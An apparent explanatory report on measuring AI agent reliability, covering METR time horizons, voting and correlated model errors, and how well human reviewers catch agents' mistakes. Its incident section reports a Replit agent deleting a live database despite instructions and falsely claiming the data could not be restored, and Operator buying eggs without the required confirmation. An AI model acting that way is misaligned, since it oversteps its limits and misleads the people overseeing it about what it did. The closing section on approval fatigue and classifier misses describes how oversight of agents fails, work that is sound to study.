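The best-known tests come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Experienced professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer can score automatically. A task's length is the average time that the successful people needed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success, P, on a task of length t. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write this curve as

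log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

where α is higher for a more capable agent, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which P is one half, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which P is 0.8. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

GPT-4, a model from 2023, has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes, meaning that it completes half of the tasks that take a person that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Horizons at 80% are much shorter. The first estimates for Opus 4.6, before METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%. An agent with those horizons would complete half of the tasks that take a person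 nearly two working days, but fail one in five of those that take about an hour.

These numbers are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there were few very long tasks and that the best agents had nearly exhausted the whole set. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a shortage of tasks was already a problem in 2025, when the leading models had horizons of one to four hours and the original set included just 14 tasks in that range. METR (2026) added longer tasks in January, but had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of all the tasks, the length is an expert's estimate rather than an average of people's times.

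The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

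Longer tasks aren't always harder. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increased as task length rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's series of time horizons stopped in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer tests of public models on skills used in AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that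 required judgment. For example, when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

For most dangerous roles, even a 99% success rate would be far too low, since it means 10,000 failures in a million tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would be the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an agent completes 99% of the time. Estimating it would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and it is difficult to time people properly on those. A few broken tasks could also change the result.

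By the rule of three, an agent must complete about 300 different tasks of similar length without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 1%. Nguyen and Fithian analyzed a set of 228 tasks of all lengths. Completing all of them would show only that an agent's failure rate, averaged over tasks of a few seconds and tasks of many hours, is below about 1.3%. The tasks fall into 79 families of related tasks, and if an agent tends to pass or fail a whole family together, the limit is closer to 3.8%.

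Six runs of one task are much weaker evidence of how often an agent fails than one run each of six different tasks, because repeated runs of a task often give the same result. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

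If mistakes in the instructions or the scoring make 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent can score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon will come out as zero. Testers can tolerate a few such tasks when they measure a 50% horizon, but to measure a 99% horizon they would have to find and remove almost all of them.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. That is a reasonable guess, but a growth rate doesn't establish how long the 99% horizon is now.

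### Estimating the 99% horizon from a curve

Instead of measuring the 99% horizon, researchers can fit a curve where data is plentiful and extend it to where it is scarce, but the estimate then depends heavily on the choice of curve.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed the simplest model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It assumes a constant hazard rate, so the earlier arithmetic for chains applies, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. An agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 32-hour tasks. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long.

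Ord noticed at the time that people didn't fit this pattern. They succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant hazard would therefore give them about a 6% chance on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. One possible reason is that people are better at correcting their earlier mistakes. Another is that the results were averaged over people of different ability.

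In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard for agents too. Gus Hamilton had reanalyzed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to study when machines break down. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

P = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

The number k sets the curve's shape. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had longer horizons but similar values of k.

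Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any level of reliability. The table lists these horizons for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Chance of success | Horizon with constant hazard | Horizon with Weibull shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

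The two curves give the same horizon at 50%, but differ by a factor of 17 at 99%. The 99% horizon also changes a lot with a small change in k. If k were 0.9, near the top of the range for recent models, it would be about 9 minutes. On tasks longer than 16 hours, the Weibull curve gives the agent a higher chance of success than constant hazard does. For a 64-hour task, the chances are about 20% and 6%.

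Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic curve. METR's fits slightly better, but its 99% horizon is twenty times as long. If that ratio held here, 50 seconds would become about 17 minutes. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, and concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

A falling hazard doesn't mean that an agent becomes safer the longer it works, because the curves compare tasks of different lengths and the data record only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. Ord had pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. If an agent has a constant hazard that is low on some kinds of task and high on others, the long tasks it completes will mostly be of the easier kind, so the average hazard will seem to fall with length. GPT-5's record of always passing some tasks and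 always failing others fits this explanation. The falling hazard is also compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that a programming agent did worse after a failed edit.

Testing agents on more short tasks could help decide between the curves. An agent with a 16-hour horizon should fail about 1.1% of one-minute tasks if the Weibull shape is 0.6, but only 0.07% if the hazard is constant. In 300 different one-minute tasks, the agent would fail three or four on average under the Weibull curve and probably none under a constant hazard. But if three of the 300 tasks were broken, an agent with a constant hazard would seem to follow the Weibull curve.

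The choice of curve also affects how long high reliability takes to arrive. Ord calculated that the 99% horizon should reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, if horizons double every seven months and the hazard is constant. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, the wait is about six years. If horizons double every four months, the pace that Newsroom America gives, the wait falls to about two years with a constant hazard and about three and a half years with the Weibull curve.

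None of these curves gives a good estimate of the error rate of a single action. Approving a payment or renewing a prescription may take a person a few seconds, and extending the curves that far gives absurd results. With the human shape of 0.37, a person with a 16-hour horizon could be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than a second. An operator who wants to know how often an agent sends money to the wrong account should count the wrong payments in a large sample.

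### Success on real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Testers and agents get clear instructions but little background, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. METR found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

Companies have begun to publish results from their own work, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which examines how its researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. One company's agents can therefore be more than three times as likely to fail at one part of a job as at another, so a single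 failure rate for a role is misleading.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such company data with estimates based on METR's tests. For the same models, the estimated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam's ratios for the leading models in September imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes in OpenAI's work and 9 minutes in Google's.

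The real gap may be smaller. METR had not measured these models, so the estimates were converted from the models' scores on an index of other benchmarks. The estimates also went well beyond the 16 hours that METR considered reliable. Researchers may also give agents tasks that nobody could complete, an objection that Naam discusses. But even if the estimates were several times too high, the gap would be large. An employer should expect an agent to be much less reliable on the employer's own work than in METR's tests until a trial shows otherwise.

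### Consistency and accuracy

Two agents that both succeed on 90% of tasks can present very different risks. Suppose one always succeeds on nine kinds of task and always fails on the tenth, which its operator can give to a person instead. The other fails at random on one in ten attempts at every kind of task, so no set of tasks is safe to give it. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first gets all five right on 90% of tasks, and the second does so on only 59%.

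Rabanser and colleagues, whose proposal for minimum safety scores came up earlier, designed twelve measures to capture such differences. The measures fall into four groups:

- *Consistency* is whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- *Robustness* is how much accuracy the agent keeps when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rephrases the request.
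- *Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones.
- *Safety* is whether the agent obeys its constraints and how much harm its failures do.

The order of an agent's actions matters even when the final result is right. If an agent sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock and sometimes afterwards, an interruption between the two steps will occasionally leave a customer charged for goods that are out of stock.

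In the February 2026 version of their paper, Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only modestly. They identify consistency and predictability as the areas that most need research. More capable models have come out since, so the scores are out of date, but reliability still needs to be measured separately from accuracy.

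Newer agents may still make fewer mistakes than older ones despite this finding, because the reliability measures are designed to be independent of accuracy. An agent that fails every task in the same way can score as perfectly consistent, and an agent whose accuracy rises from 80% to 90% makes half as many errors even if its reliability score stays the same. Reliability matters more than accuracy for judging whether an operator can tell in advance which tasks to withhold from the agent, and whether the agent's confidence is a good enough reason to let it act without approval.

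### Guessing

Some errors happen because a model answers when it should say it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions, AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a share of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A month earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

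Suppose two models each know the answers to 60% of a set of questions. One guesses on 59% of the rest and gets about 24% of all the questions wrong. The other guesses on 4% of the rest and gets 1.6% of all the questions wrong, about one-fifteenth as many. An operator might therefore reduce errors more by choosing a model that guesses less than by choosing one that knows slightly more.

These rates don't measure how often agents make errors when they act. The questions are deliberately hard, and an agent at work can often look up what it doesn't know. A model could also get a perfect score by declining to answer every question, so the rate means little unless the model also answers many questions correctly.

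### Whether some error is unavoidable

People sometimes cite mathematical results to argue that language models will always make mistakes. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that every language model must answer some questions wrongly, however its developers train it. But the proof doesn't show how often such questions come up, and in a particular job they might never come up.

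*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) links how often a language model makes false statements to how well it can tell true statements from false ones. Developers first train a model to imitate a large body of text. The model can then also be used as a judge that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If this judge often mistakes false statements for true ones, the model must give those false statements substantial probability, so it will sometimes produce them. The paper proves that the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the judge's rate of mistakes.

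The judge is bound to do badly on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because a model can't work them out the way it can work out a sum it has never seen. The paper connects the error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, because a large share suggests that many similar facts don't appear at all. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.

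The minimum error rate applies only to models that keep answering. A program that correctly answered a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore say such errors are not inevitable. They attribute the errors' persistence partly to tests that give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score.

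Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability q then expects to score

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if q is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. The rule in *Act or Escalate?* for when an agent should ask a person works in the same way.

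When an agent abstains, it avoids errors but creates work for someone else. Suppose an agent makes a million payments a day, is unsure about 2% of them, and would get half of those wrong. Passing all the unsure ones to people avoids 10,000 errors a day but leaves people with 20,000 more payments to check, which takes about 21 full-time reviewers at 30 seconds per payment. Abstaining also doesn't prevent errors when the agent is confident but mistaken. If the agent errs on 1 in 10,000 of the other 980,000 payments, it still makes about 98 errors a day.

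Neither result, then, sets a minimum error rate for an agent's actions. A model has to remember a birthday, but a pharmacy agent can look up a dose in a database. Its remaining errors may come from misreading the database or choosing the wrong patient, and these proofs give no figure for either. Only testing can show how far cheaper methods, such as those in the million-step experiment, can reduce such errors.

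### What incidents can show

Accident reports cover the real work that tests leave out. Rabanser and colleagues recount that in July 2025 an agent from the programming company Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. The agent then told the user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, that nobody could restore the data. This was false, and a user who believed it might have lost recoverable data.

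Rabanser and colleagues also describe a smaller failure that happened a few months earlier. A newspaper columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought some for $31.43 without asking, even though an OpenAI safeguard was supposed to require the user's confirmation before any purchase.

Grigorev's account of losing his course platform in February 2026 is one of the most detailed reports of an agent failure. He describes his own decisions and the agent's in the order they happened, so other programmers can see which step to block. But he doesn't say how many actions his agents had taken before that night, and without that number nobody can calculate an error rate.

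Even with the number of actions, one accident gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If his agents had taken 10,000 actions and made this one serious error, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

The estimate is distorted further because people hear about disasters more than about uneventful use. If 100,000 programmers each let an agent take 10,000 actions, and the true rate of disasters is 1 in 100 million, about ten programmers will have a disaster and may write about it. Each of them will have seen one disaster in 10,000 actions, which is 10,000 times the true rate. Readers who see ten such stories in a year might conclude that agents are extremely dangerous, because they don't hear from the roughly 99,990 programmers who had no disaster.

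Reports can also understate the problem, because companies may keep accidents quiet and some errors are never noticed. A wrong figure in a customer's account, unlike a deleted database, may go undetected for years. The 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* help show how agents mishandle files, but they are neither a complete count of such accidents nor a sample of all the work that agents do.

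Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool uses estimates how many were irreversible, but not how many were mistakes. To calculate a rate of serious errors, an operator needs both numbers for the same agent over the same period. The operator should then divide the number of errors by the number of actions that could have caused them. If an agent made one wrong deletion in a million actions, but only 200 of those actions were deletions, its error rate for deletions is 1 in 200.

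Operators already have much of this information, because their systems can log every action. To count failures, they would have to check a random sample of actions for unreported errors and restart the count whenever they changed the model. Until they publish such counts, an accident is good evidence that a particular failure can happen, which may be reason enough to block the action that caused it. Grigorev, for example, stopped letting his agent run destructive commands even though he didn't know its error rate.

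## Whether repetition and machine checks can lower the error rate

An operator can reduce an agent's errors without waiting for a better model. The agent can answer the same question several times and act only on the most common answer, or another system can check the answer before the agent acts. If this works, an agent's error rate depends on how much repetition and checking the operator uses. Repetition works very well against random mistakes, but does little when the model or its checker makes the same mistake every time.

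### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Cognizant, whose lab led the work, says in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that leading models in earlier tests failed completely beyond about eight disks.

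MAKER works as follows:

1. It splits the task into single moves. For each one, it gives the model a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but none of the earlier work. The model returns the next move and the new position.
2. It discards any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words), and asks again.
3. It keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other.
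4. It passes the winning position on to the next step.

Discarding long answers helps lower the error rate because models tend to write more when they make mistakes. About 10% of answers longer than 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones.

The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* estimates that it got 0.22% of steps wrong, so one pass through the puzzle without voting would have included about 2,300 errors. With voting, the system made none. The projected cost was $3,500, about a third of a cent per move. A more accurate model, o3-mini, would have cost $9,400. The open model gpt-oss-20B made errors 16 times as often as GPT-4.1 mini, but it was cheap enough that the projected cost was only $1,700, even with a required lead of six votes.

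### How voting reduces errors

Suppose each sample is right with probability q, and all the wrong samples give the same answer, which is the worst case for voting. If sampling stops when one answer leads by k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^k)

If a sequence of votes ends with the right answer k votes ahead, swapping its right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The new sequence is ((1 − q)/q)^k times as likely as the original. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so it equals the odds against the right answer.

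The table shows the results for a model that gets 99% of single steps right, over the 1,048,575 steps of the puzzle.

| Required lead, k | Chance of an error per step | Expected errors | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 107 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three to four votes takes about a third more votes and divides the expected number of errors by 99. A task a hundred times as long would need a lead only about one vote larger to have the same chance of success.

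GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than this, so a lead of three votes gave it about a 99% chance of a flawless run. By the rule of three, the run shows only that the error rate after voting was below about 3 in a million, a much weaker result than the formula's prediction of roughly 1 in 100 million.

The puzzle also suits voting unusually well. A short computer program can solve it, and the researchers gave the model the strategy, so MAKER showed that a system can carry out a known plan but did not show that it can find one. In a preliminary experiment, a more general version that also voted on how to divide up the work multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and solved about 95% of six-digit problems.

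### Steps on which the model is usually wrong

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one. Suppose that on ten of the million steps, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins only 23% of the time, and if the required lead is ten, only 2%. The chance of getting all ten steps right falls from about 1 in 10,000 without voting to 1 in 2.6 million with a lead of three. An operator is unlikely to find these steps in advance, since a random test of 10,000 steps has only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

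MAKER came close to this problem on one step, where the model repeatedly read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. The right answer needed 18 rounds of voting to win. Earlier, the researchers had run the model twice on the same 10,000 steps and found none that it got wrong both times. That result is encouraging, but by the rule of three it is still consistent with repeated errors on up to 3 in 10,000 steps, about 60 times the rate expected from independent errors.

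Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle on which step-by-step voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two groups of pieces by sliding and jumping them. With 13 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 195 moves, but OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few of those moves. With voting, it solved the puzzle in 76% of attempts at 11 pieces a side, 16% at 12 and none at 13.

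To fix this, they have the model work out several moves ahead whenever its first answers differ, so it can notice moves that lead to trouble. This raised success with 13 pieces to 76%. But if the first answers all match, the system accepts them without looking ahead, so a mistake the model always makes still gets through. Different models mostly struggled with different steps, which suggests that a mixture of models might do better than one model asked many times.

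### Programs written separately

Long before language models, engineers hoped that separately written programs, voting on each output, would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that used simulated radar signals to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases.

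Six of the programs never failed, and the average was about 700 failures in a million cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. In two of the cases, eight programs failed together. About half the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson cautioned that other applications might give different results, and that voting could still be useful even if it improved reliability less than the theory predicted.

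In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common fault was again in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle is sometimes enough.

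When Ron and colleagues followed the majority in every group of three programs, the average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to about 0.3. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for a single program was already about 173.

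A broader test led to a similar conclusion. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. The figure dropped below 30% when all the programs came from one model, so combining different models helped more than repeating the same one.

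### Models that share mistakes

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For a second set of 349 models, tested on harder questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

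Adding models to a panel has limited value for the same reason. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no vote can choose a right answer that none of the models gives. In a test of 67 models on 330 maths problems, all of them were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, so no voting scheme could have scored above 94.8%. Estimates based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted that this would happen on only 2.3% of problems. An operator who measures only pairs could therefore overestimate how reliable a large panel is. Some of the 17 problems may have had faulty answer keys or overly strict automatic marking,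 in which case the true limit would be higher.

### One model checking another

Instead of voting, an operator can have a second model approve or reject each action. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple version of this, in which two models judge whether the same claims are true. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, both accept the same false claim with probability

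p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent, and 1 if both models accept exactly the same false claims. Between the models' written answers, it was about 0.25.

When errors are rare, even a modest correlation between an agent's errors and its checker's greatly raises the chance that both are wrong. Suppose each would misjudge 1 in 10,000 actions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about once in 100 million actions. With a correlation of 0.25, both would be wrong about once in 40,000. Over a million actions, the agent would make about 100 errors and the checker would catch 75% of them, compared with 99.99% if the errors were independent. Nobody has shown that the correlation stays at 0.25 when errors are this rare, and it could be higher or lower. As Butler and Finelli explained for conventional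 software, testers cannot confirm independence at extremely low failure rates.

In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments with 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. The figure would be much lower for a good agent, because half of the tested claims were false, whereas most of a good agent's actions are right. Choosing a checker from another model family made little difference. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another method, the different-family pairs did slightly worse. Choosing a more accurate checker may therefore be more useful than choosing one from another company.

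Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The operator asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But the test misses cases where both models answer both questions wrong, because those answers don't contradict each other, so passing it is only weak evidence that the models share no errors.

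Using one model to check another can also distort the measured error rate. Kim and colleagues simulated a model that grades other models' answers by comparing them with its own. It overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. An operator who counts an agent's errors this way may therefore find too few, so people have to check some of the grades, though people miss errors too.

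Where people can write a fixed rule, such as one that rejects every illegal move in the Towers of Hanoi, ordinary software that applies it is usually a better check than a second model, because it doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first model. A move that passes the check may still be wrong, since the rule only tests whether it is legal.

### Work that suits repetition

Voting helps only if a task divides into small steps, each with a right answer that the model is more likely to give than any wrong one. Larger steps take much more computation, because two long answers rarely match exactly. Voting can also fail when a task has many right answers. *DIANOIA* (2026) explains that correct computer programs can take many forms, which splits the vote. If 60% of samples are correct but divide evenly among six forms, each form gets 10% of the votes, and a single wrong answer with 20% can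 win. The system in *DIANOIA* avoids this by running the programs and judging the results instead of counting matching answers.

The samples also have to come before anything takes effect. An agent choosing a dose, for example, can repeat the calculation five times but can give the dose only once. An operator can often meet this requirement by separating the decision from the action and voting only on the decision.

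| Kind of work | Does voting suit it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying figures from invoices into accounts | Yes | Each figure has one right value, and the agent can compare samples before saving it |
| Looking up a standard dose | Yes | A table gives the answer, and the agent can repeat the lookup |
| Writing software | Partly | Tests can replace votes, but only for the faults they cover |
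| Diagnosing a complicated illness | Partly | The agent can repeat its reasoning, but experts may disagree about the answer |
| Negotiating a contract | Hardly | Many replies are reasonable, and the other side reacts to each one |
| Controlling a machine in an emergency | Often not | There may be no time for more samples |

Cognizant suggests that systems like MAKER could work in hospitals, factories and government. They suit some of that work, such as processing routine forms. But someone first has to divide the work into steps, and a wrong division would affect every vote that follows.

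Voting also can't correct false information. *Designing for Doubt* notes that if an agent makes an unverified assumption early in a task, its later steps build on that assumption. If a patient's record omits an allergy, every sample may approve the same dangerous drug. More votes would probably not have saved Grigorev's course platform either, because the destroy command seemed logical even to him. Checking what the command was about to delete could have saved it.

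For work that does suit repetition, these results are evidence against a fixed error rate. Operators can reduce random errors cheaply, as MAKER did at a third of a cent per step. The remaining mistakes are ones that the model makes consistently, and more votes won't remove them. A better model, better information or an outside check may remove some of them, but an operator can't assume that the remaining error rate is low without testing the agent on the actual work.

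### When every copy fails at once

Shared mistakes also matter across companies. Suppose 10,000 pharmacies each use an agent that fails on 1% of days, and each failure leaves faulty records that only a specialist can repair. The country has enough specialists to repair 200 pharmacies a day. If the failures are scattered, about 100 pharmacies fail on a typical day, the specialists repair them all, and customers go to another pharmacy in the meantime. If all the pharmacies use the same model and it fails everywhere on one day in a hundred, the average is still 100 failures a day, but all 10,000 pharmacies fail at once. Customers then have nowhere else to go, and the repairs take 50 days.

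Insurance works in a similar way. If each of 10,000 companies has a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss and the losses are independent, an insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year, with little variation. If the losses all happen together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average is the same, but an insurer with $150 million in reserve would go bankrupt in the bad year.

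Models that share errors can also misjudge the same person repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 companies that each used a language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each company chose a model at random, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, which was the same at every company, so the models did not necessarily reject all of them wrongly. But if one model misjudges an applicant and the others make the same mistake, the applicant has less chance of a fairer result elsewhere.

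Clustering makes only some kinds of error worse. If a thousand patients get the wrong medicine at once, each is usually no worse off than if it had happened to them alone, unless hospitals run out of beds or antidotes. A burst of identical errors is also easier to notice than the same number of scattered ones. Simultaneous failure is most dangerous when people need a substitute, such as another pharmacy, bank or power supplier, and the substitute uses the same model.

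Using models from several companies would reduce this risk, but not in proportion to the number of companies, because the models make some of the same errors. Operators can also update the copies in stages. If an update goes first to 1% of the pharmacies, a new fault reaches 100 of them instead of 10,000, and the operator has a chance to find it before updating the rest. Staged updates help even if different models make the same errors, but they would not help with an old fault that a new drug name triggers everywhere at once.

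## Whether human reviewers catch agents' errors

Repetition and machine checks leave the mistakes that a model makes consistently, and operators often count on a person to catch those. If an agent errs at a rate p and a reviewer catches a share d of the errors before they take effect, the rate that gets through is

p(1 − d)

Suppose an agent errs once in 10,000 actions and its reviewer catches 90% of the errors. One error then gets through in every 100,000 actions. A second reviewer cuts this to one in a million if they catch 90% of the errors the first missed. But the two reviewers may tend to miss the same errors. If the second catches only half of what the first missed, one error gets through in every 200,000 actions.

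Small changes in a reviewer's detection rate, d, matter most when d is high. A reviewer whose rate slips from 90% to 80% lets through twice as many errors. Many operators depend on this rate without knowing what it is. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the agents' work.

### People supervising agents

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, one of Claude Code's permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

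Anthropic used the study to justify making automatic approval the default. The testers had no data of their own to lose, so programmers guarding a live database might do better. But in real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. Nor is it proof of trust, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or pressure to keep moving.

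The testers would also have added little to Anthropic's automatic classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 (5%) of those. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, so they tended to miss the same commands it did. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

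People who inspect an agent's finished work seem to catch more. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

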